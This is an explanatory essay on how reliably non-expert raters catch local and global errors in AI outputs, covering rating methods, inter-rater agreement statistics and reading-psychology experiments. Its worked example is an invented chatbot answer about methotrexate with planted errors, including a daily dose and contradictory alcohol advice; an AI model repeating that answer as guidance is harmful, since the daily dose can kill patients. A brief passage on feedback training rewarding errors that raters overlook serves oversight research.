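# How reliably non-experts detect local and global errors in AI outputs

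## Local errors, global errors and two ways of rating

AI developers pay people, called raters, to judge what their systems write, and academic researchers do the same when they compare systems. A non-expert rater has no training in the subject of the output, such as a history graduate reading about blood pressure or a cardiologist reading about contract law. One claim is that non-expert raters can reliably point to a faulty passage but are poor judges of whether a whole answer is sound. Testing that claim requires specifying what kind of error the rater faces and what kind of judgement the rater has to give.

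### An answer with four errors

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis has just been prescribed methotrexate, a drug that dampens the immune system, and asks a chatbot what to expect. The reply below is invented, and nobody should follow it.

> Methotrexate calms an overactive immune system and is one of the standard first treatments for rheumatoid arthritis. You do not need to change your habits while taking it, and a glass of wine with dinner is fine. Doctors began giving it to leukaemia patients in the years after the Second World War ended in 1955, and later found that much smaller amounts help inflamed joints. A usual dose is 15 mg by mouth once a day. Most people notice less pain and stiffness within six to twelve weeks. Your doctor will order regular blood tests to check your liver and your blood count. Methotrexate can strain the liver, so drinking any alcohol during treatment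 is unsafe.

A local error is confined to one statement, such as a wrong date for the end of the Second World War, which ended in 1945. Telling patients to take methotrexate for arthritis every day is also a local error. The correct schedule is once a week, and people who took it daily by mistake have died. A global error shows only when the reader considers the answer as a whole. For example, an answer about methotrexate might allow wine in the first paragraph and forbid it in the last. It might also omit a warning about pregnancy, although the drug can cause miscarriage and birth defects.

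The year and the dose are local errors, because a reader can point to one short passage and say what is wrong with it. The error in the dose is a single word, "day" instead of "week". The advice on alcohol and the missing pregnancy warning are global errors, which a reader can find only by considering distant parts of the text, or all of it, together. Neither sentence about alcohol looks odd by itself, and a rater cannot know that the pregnancy warning is missing before reaching the last line.

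Extent has little to do with harm. The wrong year is harmless and the wrong dose could kill, yet both are local.

The line between local and global errors is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes ContraDoc, a collection of documents that contradict themselves, and illustrates the simplest type of contradiction with "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney". Readers would easily notice the contradiction if these sentences were side by side, but if they were ten pages apart, readers would have to remember the first when they reached the second. That distance makes a contradiction a global error, and anything that shortens it makes the error more like a local one.

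### Marking passages and scoring the whole

In span annotation, the rater marks each faulty stretch of text (a span), often adding the type of error and its severity. Translation researchers have two standard versions, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) and the simpler ESA (Error Span Annotation). *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers, uses span annotation outside translation. Two native speakers independently read each answer, highlighted whatever seemed wrong, and recorded a type, an explanation and a level of importance for every span. In a second round, each rater checked the other's spans, and both checked further spans proposed by a language model, partly to catch errors the people had missed. The final collection includes only spans that all the human checkers agreed were faulty.

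Marking errors may not be the easier form of rating, even though the rater only has to point to them. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), different rounds of human marks overlapped by at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In holistic rating, the rater gives one score, label or preference for a whole output. OpenAI's outside reviewers do something close to this, according to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian report that relays the work of the news site 404 Media. The reviewer reads a user's request, sums up in a sentence what the user wanted, compares four replies from ChatGPT, and gives each an overall score from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). The method is not purely holistic, because reviewers also have to note at least three points on which the replies match or miss the intended behaviour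 and justify their choice in writing.

Scores of this sort are popular in research too. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, such as ratings from 1 to 5. One plausible reason is that more detailed checking is slow and expensive. The survey cites a detailed protocol for checking the accuracy of generated text that produced high agreement among raters and caught kinds of error that automatic measures could not, but each 300-word text took a rater 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

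### Three questions that people run together

The methotrexate answer raises three separate questions: whether the error is local or global, whether the rater marks passages or judges the whole, and whether finding the error takes knowledge that the rater lacks. The answers can combine in any of eight ways, which the table sets out with a row for each error and a column for each form of rating.

| Error | Extent | Knowledge needed | Marking passages | Scoring the whole |
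|---|---|---|---|---|
| War ended "in 1955" | Local | Common knowledge | The rater marks the year | The score may drop a little, or not at all |
| 15 mg "once a day" | Local | Medical | One word to mark, but only for a rater who knows the dose | The score stays high unless the rater knows the dose |
| Wine allowed, then forbidden | Global | None | Two passages to mark, once the rater has connected them | The score drops if the rater remembers the first paragraph |
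| No pregnancy warning | Global | Medical | Nothing on the page to mark | The score drops if the rater knows what a full answer contains |

The dose error matters most for the claim. It is entirely local, yet a layperson will miss it because "15 mg by mouth once a day" looks just like a correct instruction. The alcohol advice is a global error, but any attentive reader can find it without medical knowledge. So if a study reports that laypeople did well on local errors and badly on global ones, it matters a great deal which errors the researchers chose. If a test compares spelling mistakes with gaps in medical advice, the errors differ in both their extent and the knowledge needed to find them, and either difference could explain the result.

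The wrong dose is a realistic example. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reported that internal training documents for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, included a task in which contractors judged how helpful and truthful its dosage recommendations for the blood-pressure drug lisinopril were. In some instances, contractors were instructed to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not need to do a rigorous fact check. A quick search might well turn up the right dose, in which case the rater needs only the habit of looking things up and enough time to do so, not medical training. Whether a rater lacks the knowledge to catch an error therefore depends partly on working conditions.

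The way a task is set up can also turn a global check into a local one. *LegalWiz* (2025) describes contradictions in long legal documents as hard for both people and models to identify. It therefore used software to search the documents for pairs of passages that probably clashed, and asked people only to confirm or reject each pair. The raters agreed with each other in 96.0% of cases for contradictions within a document. But they didn't have to search the document or remember earlier passages, so this high figure covers what was in practice a local check, not finding the contradictions.

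### True statements that add up to a false picture

A rater who notices the clash in the alcohol advice can mark the two passages, but some global errors leave no faulty passage to mark. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduced the term "montage lie" for a text that consists entirely of true statements in a misleading order. The term comes from film editing, where putting real scenes in a new order creates a new meaning.

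In the true account in their example, Mike is violent, a breakup follows, and Amy's outing with John comes later. The montage version puts the outing before the violence. Every event happened, but the reader now takes the outing as the cause and partly blames Amy. Someone who checked each sentence separately against the true account would mark every sentence correct.

To produce many such texts, Zheng and colleagues started from summaries of books and recaps of television episodes. A language model split each summary into a chronological list of events. The researchers then shuffled the list by a controlled amount, and the model wrote a new text from it one event at a time, treating each event as following the one before. They measured the degree of shuffling as the share of event pairs whose order had flipped. A list of *n* events contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. At the hardest level, the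 share is between 0.05 and 0.15, so a story of ten events, which has 45 pairs, would have three to six flipped pairs.

The researchers tested automatic evaluators on the resulting 1,303 sets of texts, with the source document available. They scored the evaluators by AUC-ROC, roughly the chance that an evaluator rates a true text above a false one, so guessing gives 50%. FactScore, which breaks a text into single facts and checks each one, reached 50.45% with GPT-4o mini doing the checking, no better than guessing. The same model reached 64.23%, still a weak result, when it judged each text as a whole. The researchers also built an evaluator that checks single facts and then their order. It reached 65.25%, well above FactScore but only about one point above judging each text as a whole.

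These results are for a small model that is now old, and the study did not test how often lay readers notice a montage lie. Two people did check the quality of the data by judging whether 200 of the lies differed in meaning from the true summary. At each level of difficulty, they judged that 96 to 100% did. The shift in meaning is therefore clear when the truth is available for comparison, but a rater who has only the lie is in a much worse position, because a montage lie need not contradict itself. A later paper, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), also treats true fragments as a way to lead language models to false beliefs.

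Montage lies are a limiting case for the claim about raters. Every passage in them is true, so skill at marking faulty passages doesn't help. The rater has to object to the whole, which requires either knowing the real story or having the source and reading it.

### Who the raters are and what their ratings are for

Non-expert raters in academic studies are often crowd workers, who are recruited and paid per task through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. AI companies mostly recruit their raters through intermediaries. The Nation (2025) printed an estimate of up to 12,000 contracted AI workers at Google, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports, citing an internal document, that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

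Many of these people are experts in something. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes brokers that supply AI companies with programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, who then work under tight time limits. But expertise only helps if the right prompt reaches the right person. In December 2024 Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a report that Google had changed its instructions to contractors who rated Gemini, its current chatbot. Before the change, they could skip prompts far outside their expertise. Afterwards, they were told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the background. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The point about formatting is fair, but a rater who follows the instruction on the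 methotrexate answer will rate the prose, the tone and perhaps the history, but not the dose.

One of the three main uses of ratings is to compare systems. Gehrmann and colleagues cite two relevant findings. Crowd workers tended to judge generated text more by its form than by its content. In machine translation, non-expert ratings often led to mistaken claims that systems had outdone human translators, although experts could identify the errors. These findings could mean that non-experts judge whole texts badly, but they may equally show that the raters lacked knowledge or training that the experts had.

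Another use is training by human feedback, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* describes as training on model outputs that carry human preference labels. Typically, raters choose the best of two or more answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters regularly overlook a kind of error, this training does not penalize it, and if they prefer confident answers that contain the error, the training rewards it.

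The remaining use is safety review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, along with choosing preferred answers.

Raters in the field may score low because they are bored or rushed, even if they could have found the error had they tried. One contractor told 404 Media, according to International Business Times, that they ignored the results and chose at random, or picked the worst answer on purpose. Other contractors lost their assignments for having an AI system do the work.

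### The claim, and what would count for and against it

The claim is that non-expert raters reliably detect local errors when they mark passages, but detect global errors poorly when they judge the whole output. These two cases differ in both the extent of the error and the form of the rating. Studies could therefore support both parts of the claim without showing which difference makes raters worse.

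The best test would have the same raters use each form of rating in turn on the same outputs, with errors planted in known places so that the accuracy of their judgements is easy to measure. If the claim is right, raters using span annotation should find a large share of the local errors (a high hit rate) and mark few places where nothing is wrong (few false alarms). Their holistic scores should barely change when an output contains a contradiction or an omission, even one they had the knowledge to recognise.

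Several results would count against it. Raters might miss many everyday local errors, like the year 1955. They might catch contradictions about as often as wrong dates, or give whole outputs scores that track the trusted answer well. The gap between local and global errors might also disappear once both kinds require the same knowledge. In that case the problem would be what raters know, and a better-matched rater or a reference text would help more than a new rating form.

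Agreement between raters doesn't show whether their ratings are correct. For example, two laypeople agree perfectly when both mistakenly accept a dose of 15 mg of methotrexate a day.

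## How agreement is measured for marked passages and for scores

Researchers who study raters often have no trusted answer to check them against, so they give the same outputs to two or more people and count how often their judgments match. Much of the evidence on marking and scoring is therefore reported as an agreement figure, and the same two raters can look careless or almost unanimous depending on the formula used to calculate it.

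### Two raters and 100 sentences

Suppose two raters read an AI-written text of 100 sentences and flag every sentence that seems to contain an error. Both flag the same 5 sentences, each flags another 5 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 85.

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of sentences on which the raters made the same decision. Here that is (5 + 85)/100 = 0.90. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, that percent agreement can overstate reliability when one label is much more common than the other. If both raters had picked their 10 sentences at random, they would on average have flagged 1 sentence in common and passed over 81 in common, for an agreement of 0.82.

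Chance-corrected statistics try to remove this luck. Several of them have the form

(*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The statistics differ in how they estimate *P*ₑ.

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater flags sentences. Both raters flag 10% of sentences, so by chance they would both flag a sentence with probability 0.10 × 0.10 and both pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90. Chance agreement, *P*ₑ, is therefore 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

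Randolph's kappa assumes instead that a guessing rater would use every label equally often. With two labels, *P*ₑ is 0.50, so the result is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. This assumption fits poorly here because neither rater flagged close to half of the sentences.

Gwet's AC1 sets *P*ₑ at 2π(1 − π) when there are two labels, where π is the average share of sentences that the raters flag. Here that is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Gwet introduced AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) because kappa sometimes gives odd results, known as the paradoxes of kappa. For example, if two raters each flag one sentence out of 100 and choose different ones, they agree on 98 sentences, yet kappa is −0.01, while AC1 is 0.98.

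Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, here 0.10, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *D*ₑ is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from all 200 (20 flags and 180 passes) would differ. This is 2 × 20 × 180/(200 × 199) = 0.181, so alpha is 0.447. When two raters label everything, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, which is 0.444 here, although James treats them as equivalent. Alpha is popular because it also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and numerical scores.

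F1 leaves out the 85 sentences that nobody flagged. Take the first rater's flags as the reference. The second rater found 5 of those 10 (recall), and 5 of the second rater's own 10 flags were on the list (precision). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which in terms of the counts is

F1 = 2 × shared flags / (first rater's flags + second rater's flags) = 10/20 = 0.50.

It doesn't matter which rater serves as the reference. *RLIMS-P*, a paper on software for searching biology articles, points out that switching the raters only swaps precision and recall.

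Many researchers describe kappa-type values using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, although James notes that its thresholds are not universally accepted. On that scale, these two raters' agreement is "moderate" by Cohen's kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

### How the error rate changes the figures

Most of these statistics depend not only on the formula but also on how many errors the raters flag. The table compares the original pair of raters with two other pairs, again for 100 sentences. In one pair, each rater flags 10 sentences at random. The other pair reads a much worse text, and each rater flags 50 sentences, 45 of which the other rater also flags.

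| Statistic | 10 flags each, 5 shared | 10 random flags each, 1 shared | 50 flags each, 45 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.447 | 0.005 | 0.801 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The first and last pairs each disagree on 10 sentences, but Cohen's kappa is 0.44 for one pair and 0.80 for the other. AC1 is higher for the pair with the lower kappa.

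The random pair shows how AC1 and Randolph's kappa can mislead. Two people who flag sentences blindly get an AC1 of 0.78, which many readers would take for good agreement. Gwet defends AC1 by arguing that raters guess only on difficult items, so their agreement on the many easy ones is not luck. That is reasonable for raters who really read the text. But when errors are rare, it is easy to agree that most sentences are fine and harder to agree on which ones are not. Cohen's kappa, alpha and F1 are more informative about the harder task.

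Agreement figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies share both the statistic and the error rate. This applies to laypeople's marks and to expert judgements, including the physicians' ratings of medical answers in CQA-Eval. Readers can also conclude less from a bare percentage, such as the 96.0% agreement on contradictions in LegalWiz, if they don't know how many of the proposed pairs the raters confirmed.

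Some researchers report several statistics for this reason. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which uses language models as safety raters, reports alpha, Cohen's kappa and percent agreement. In some of its settings nearly every label is "no", so kappa and alpha can be low even though the judges mostly agree. But James cites a review of 591 language datasets which found that many papers report kappa-type figures without accounting for such imbalance.

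Kappa is undefined when two reviewers give every output the same rating, because expected agreement is then 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. *From risk classification to clinical action*, which tested chatbots' advice on preventing diabetic foot ulcers, had two reviewers rate 100 outputs. For some questions, kappa could not be calculated because the reviewers' ratings were all identical, even though this meant they agreed on every output.

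### When raters choose their own passages

In span annotation, raters decide where each mark begins and ends instead of judging ready-made units such as sentences. This makes kappa difficult to calculate, because its formula requires the number of items both raters left unmarked. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, point out that this number is usually undefined when people mark phrases. A text contains a huge number of possible phrases, and nobody can say how many the raters considered and rejected.

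F1 avoids the difficulty because it uses only the marks. Hripcsak and Rothschild also show that kappa approaches F1 as the number of unmarked items grows. In the 100-sentence example, kappa was 0.44 and F1 was 0.50. If the text had 1,000 sentences and the raters flagged the same ones, kappa would be 0.495.

F1 still needs a rule for when two marks count as the same. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *MisSpans*, give the example "Vaccines cause serious long term side effects in children." One rater marks "cause serious long term" and the other marks "long term side effects". The raters clearly object to the same claim, but their F1 can be anything from 0 to 1:

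| Rule for comparing the two marks | F1 |
|---|---|
| The marks must be identical | 0 |
| At least 80% of the shorter mark must overlap | 0 |
| Count shared characters | 0.40 |
| Split the marks into shared and unshared pieces | 0.50 |
| Any overlap counts as a match | 1 |

Under the character rule, the marks are 23 and 22 characters long and share 9, so F1 is 18/45. The fourth rule, which Liu and colleagues call exact matching, cuts the marks into "cause serious", "long term" and "side effects". Only "long term" is shared, so F1 is 2/(2 + 1 + 1). James uses "exact" for the first rule, which is stricter, so readers cannot tell from the word alone how researchers computed a figure.

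For the MisSpans collection, a computational linguistics researcher and an undergraduate studying English compared fake news stories with the real stories they were modelled on and marked whatever differed. On 30 stories from the final collection, F1 between the raters was 0.703 with exact matching and 0.846 when any overlap counted. At the end of the pilot phase, the figures had been 0.755 and 0.854. The raters mostly noticed the same false details but drew the boundaries differently.

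These are good results for span annotation, but the conditions were favourable. The raters had the true story in front of them, practised over several rounds and discussed their differences. For the 30 final stories, the researchers also settled a common type of disagreement, over whether to mark one long passage or several short ones, before calculating the figures. In a fake story about a footballer convicted of murder, one rater marked a whole passage about his "multitudes of supporters" being happy to see him "vindicated". The other marked only those two phrases, as separate errors. Liu and colleagues accept that both choices are defensible.

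The matching rule can even change which of two raters looks better. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, compared error marks by AI systems with those of professional translators. When they required an 80% overlap, the automatic evaluator xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28 and the language model Mistral-Large scored 0.23. When they counted shared characters, Mistral-Large led by 0.28 to 0.26. Both gaps are small, and a reader who saw only one set of scores could easily mistake the ranking for a finding. Readers would also need to know the matching rule behind the earlier figure of at most 0.51, for overlap between rounds of human translation marks, before comparing it with the 0.846 in MisSpans.

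Krippendorff designed a version of alpha, called unitized alpha, for this kind of task, and Thellmann and colleagues use it as an additional check. Unitized alpha keeps the form 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ but treats the text as a continuous line, with each rater's marks as stretches of it. In his original version, disagreement between two overlapping marks grows with the distance between their starting points and between their end points. A mark that falls where the other rater left the text blank adds disagreement according to its full length. The expected disagreement comes from pairing the raters' marked and blank stretches in all possible positions. A completely missed passage therefore adds much more disagreement than a small difference in boundaries, without a cut-off such as 80%.

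Other researchers adapt ordinary alpha to spans, which makes comparisons with holistic ratings look easier than they are. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), students judged whether online posts were toxic and marked the toxic words. Alpha was 0.56 for the overall verdict and 0.55 for the marked words. Marking words produced no better agreement than judging the whole post, which at first sight is evidence against the claim about non-experts.

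The similar alphas don't show that the two tasks were equally easy to agree on. Two verdicts either match or they don't, while the alpha for marks gives partial credit when two sets of words overlap. Six students judged toxicity, but only three of them were still available to mark words. Those three marked only posts already judged toxic, and in a third of these they marked the entire sentence.

### Agreement on scores and averages

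A statistic for agreement on numerical scores should count large differences more than small ones. If one rater gives 5 out of 5, a second rater who gives 4 disagrees less than one who gives 1. Krippendorff's alpha can account for this by measuring disagreement as the squared difference between two scores, so a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one.

Correlation is also common, but it measures whether raters rank outputs similarly, not whether they give the same scores. If one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, their correlation is perfect although they disagree on every answer.

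The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the raters. In the study of foot-ulcer advice, the reviewers gave identical scores for how much information an answer covered in 60 of 100 cases, and the ICC was 0.661. For coverage of the measures the researchers considered mandatory, the reviewers gave identical scores in 71 cases, but the ICC was only 0.344. A likely explanation is that the second set of scores varied less, so each disagreement made up a larger share of the variation. The 0.344 estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.042 to 0.687.

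The size of the unit matters as much for scores as for spans. In the 100-sentence example, both raters found 10 errors, so comparing only the totals would show perfect agreement, even though the raters chose the same sentence only half of the time.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) shows how large this effect can be with real ratings. Four AI systems turned data such as weather forecasts and ice hockey results into prose. Three researchers from the team marked the errors in 240 of the texts and labelled each error as one of four types. The team calculated alpha for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the number of errors in each text, and for each system's average number of errors.

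| Type of error | Tokens | Errors per text | System averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.369 | 0.578 | 0.902 |
| Incorrect fact | 0.370 | 0.549 | 0.810 |
| Not checkable | 0.399 | 0.530 | 0.498 |
| Misleading | 0.020 | 0.033 | −0.072 |
| Other | 0.342 | 0.710 | 0.871 |

The 0.902 measures only how well the raters agreed about which systems made more errors, which was what Song and colleagues wanted to know. The raters agreed much less about how many errors a given text contained, and less still about where those errors were. Part of the increase in alpha from tokens to systems comes from the statistic, because the alpha for tokens compares error types and the other two compare numbers. Averages also hide disagreements that cancel out. If one rater finds an extra error in the first text and another finds one in the second, the system's average is the same for both raters.

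The results for misleading passages are the most relevant to global errors. Song and colleagues define these as passages that are not strictly false but would probably give the reader a wrong impression, such as "used to be an actor" for someone who still is one. Even three experienced researchers with the data in front of them hardly agreed on these. But such passages were rare, which alone can lower alpha. The team's main automatic evaluator marked 35 of them in the same texts, compared with 284 incorrect facts. The team also told raters not to count omissions as errors, so the study does not measure agreement on them.

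### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose 10 of the 100 sentences in the example contain errors, five with wrong historical dates and five with wrong drug doses. Two historians each flag only the five wrong dates. Their Cohen's kappa is 1, although both missed half of the errors.

If a pharmacist replaces one historian, and flags the five doses but misses the dates, each rater is as accurate as before, since each finds five real errors and flags nothing that is correct. They never flag the same sentence, so their F1 is 0 and their kappa is −0.05. Their agreement is low because they know different things, not because they are bad at the task, and pooling their marks would catch all ten errors.

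James also distinguishes reliability, meaning that raters are consistent, from validity, meaning that they measure what they should. Experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share biases, and tight deadlines may raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgments. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* therefore measures the two separately, using a form of kappa for agreement between classifiers, and precision and recall for how well their labels match the truth.

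Hit rates and false alarms measure accuracy directly. Suppose a rater reads the same 100 sentences, 10 of which contain real errors, and flags 17, including 8 of those 10. The hit rate, or recall, is 80%, and the other 9 flags are false alarms.

Researchers can report those 9 false alarms as 10% of the 90 correct sentences or as 53% of the rater's 17 marks. If the text had only one error and the rater were just as careful, the rater would raise about 10 false alarms and find at most one real error. Judging a rater requires both the hit rate and the false alarms, because someone who flags every sentence has a hit rate of 100%.

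The same terms apply to holistic ratings, where rejecting a faulty answer is a hit and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. But a holistic rating doesn't show what the rater noticed. A rater might reject the methotrexate answer because its tone is too casual, without noticing the wrong dose or the conflicting advice about alcohol. The rejection would count as a hit, but span annotation would show that the rater had found none of the errors.

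## How people check texts for contradictions and arguments for bad steps

Psychologists have long planted errors in texts and counted how many of them readers find. Because the researchers know where each error is, they can measure hit rates and false alarms, not just agreement among readers. A rater who looks for a contradiction or a wrong fact in AI output faces much the same task, though the readers in these experiments were not judging AI output.

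### Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked 94 psychology students to search short texts for contradictions. Each student read three texts, on the Black Death, inflation and politics in the media, two of which ended with a pair of contradictory sentences. In the politics text, a sentence about frequent swings in voters' preferences came just before one explaining the "stability" of their opinions. Students who found a contradiction wrote down the numbers of the two sentences and explained why they conflicted, which is a simple form of span annotation.

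Half of the students read a single paragraph with the contradiction at the end, and the other half read the same paragraph after two introductory ones. Glenberg and colleagues also varied the wording of the last sentence, presenting the contradictory information either as something the reader already knew ("this stability") or as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

| Length of text | Missed when worded as known | Missed when worded as new |
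|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 5 of 47 (11%) | 15 of 47 (32%) |
| Three paragraphs | 17 of 47 (36%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Students missed 20 of 94 contradictions in the shorter texts and 46 of 94 in the longer ones, although the two contradictory sentences were always next to each other and only the amount of text before them changed. A study that tests local errors in short passages and global errors in long documents would therefore make local errors look easier to detect than they are.

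Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers try to connect each sentence to something they have already read. In a single paragraph, they have little besides the previous sentence to connect it to, so they notice the contradiction. A longer text offers more possible connections, so they can miss it. The wording also matters because readers look back to find out what "this stability" refers to, but can add a new conclusion to what they know without looking back.

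Students with more to read don't seem to have been more reluctant to report contradictions. In texts without a planted contradiction, 19% of them wrongly reported one in the last two sentences, compared with 15% of students who read one paragraph.

The students also rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4. They gave a 3 or 4 in 45 of the 66 cases where they missed the contradiction and in 97 of the 122 where they found it, so a high rating was little help in telling whether they had found it. Glenberg and colleagues call it the illusion of knowing when a reader misses a contradiction but reports understanding the text well. They propose that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong. The students were rating their own understanding and not the text, but a rater who feels that an answer makes sense has little reason to lower its score.

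### Contradictions with earlier passages

Glenberg and colleagues also describe an unpublished experiment with a global contradiction. Near the end of a 1,600-word text about how people perceive the size of objects, one sentence contradicted something that readers could have inferred from earlier passages. No reader noticed, and 95% were confident that they had understood the passage. The contradiction depended on an inference about an unfamiliar subject, and nobody had told these readers to look for contradictions, so its distance from the earlier passages may not be the main reason they missed it.

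Albrecht and O'Brien (1993) measured reading times instead of asking people to report errors. In one of their stories, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. Some readers had learned earlier that she was a vegetarian, and others that she loved junk food. Readers took longer to read about the order when it clashed with the earlier description. One explanation is that the new sentence automatically brings back related information from memory.

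Readers are therefore sensitive to at least some distant contradictions, but a rater might slow down at the cheeseburger and read on without reporting an error. Rayner and colleagues (2006) also found that readers were less likely to notice a mismatch between a word and what it referred to when more sentences separated the two.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The error is local, since only one name is wrong.

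Erickson and Mattson first studied the illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that they warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they knew the relevant facts. When they judged statements as true or false instead, they accepted 26.5% of the faulty ones. The illusion disappeared when the wrong name, such as Nixon, had no connection with the story.

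Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, argue that people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept an approximate match. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often miss the error because Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, but they never miss it if the name is Nixon. To test this explanation, the researchers sometimes first asked a question that drew attention to a difference between Moses and Noah, such as which sea Moses parted. Participants then caught 59% of the errors, compared with 47% after an unrelated question, according to a table in Büttner (2002), *Moses and the Ark*.

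People might also miss the error because they are busy answering the question. To test this, Kamas and colleagues asked some participants only to sort questions into faulty and normal ones. These participants caught 62% of the faulty questions, while participants who also had to answer caught 40%. However, the sorting group also wrongly rejected 11% of the normal questions, compared with 5% in the answering group. A measure that combines correct detections and false alarms showed no reliable improvement, which suggests that the sorting group had mainly become more willing to call any question faulty.

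Printing the critical word in capitals, in both faulty and normal questions, helped people tell the two kinds of question apart. But participants still missed 25% of the errors, compared with 34% without capitals.

Financial rewards and expertise reduce the Moses illusion but don't eliminate it. Across four experiments with 914 participants, Speckmann and Unkelbach found that the illusion persisted in multiple-choice questions and that financial rewards reduced it only slightly. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the errors were bold and underlined.

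Two other findings suggest that everyday rating conditions may make such errors harder to catch. *Memory and the Moses illusion* found that people caught errors more often when errors were more common, so raters who see mostly correct outputs may miss more of the rare mistakes. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* found that a hard-to-read font, unlike the clean text raters usually see, helped people notice faulty questions but also made them answer fewer normal questions correctly.

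People who miss an error may still sense that something is wrong. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that people were less confident in their wrong answers even when they had little chance to think. A rating form that lets people report only definite errors would not capture this doubt.

Baker and Wagner's 1987 experiment is closer to span annotation, because readers underlined false information in short paragraphs. Büttner gives the example of a sentence about bloodletting that mentions rats instead of leeches. Readers caught 80% of the errors in main clauses but only 69% in subordinate clauses, where writers usually put background information. The participants knew the relevant facts, so these hit rates usefully indicate how well people mark local errors they can recognise. Without the false-alarm rate, though, they don't show how accurate the marking was overall.

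These experiments are evidence that people don't reliably find local errors. The test was hard because the researchers chose wrong words that resembled the right ones. But a mistake in an AI answer, such as the wrong year for the end of the Second World War, can resemble the truth just as closely.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

If long texts make errors harder to find, one solution is to give each person only a small part of the text. Ought, a research nonprofit, tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The experiment was part of its work on "factored cognition", the idea that a group can solve a complex problem even if each member sees only a fragment of it.

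An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, with supporting statements (subclaims) and quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge estimated how likely a single claim or subclaim was to be true, given the evidence for that step, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument.

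One of the false claims concerned a film that China had banned. It stated that the reviewer was glad the film's *political statement* had reached audiences around the world. The argument had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
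- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

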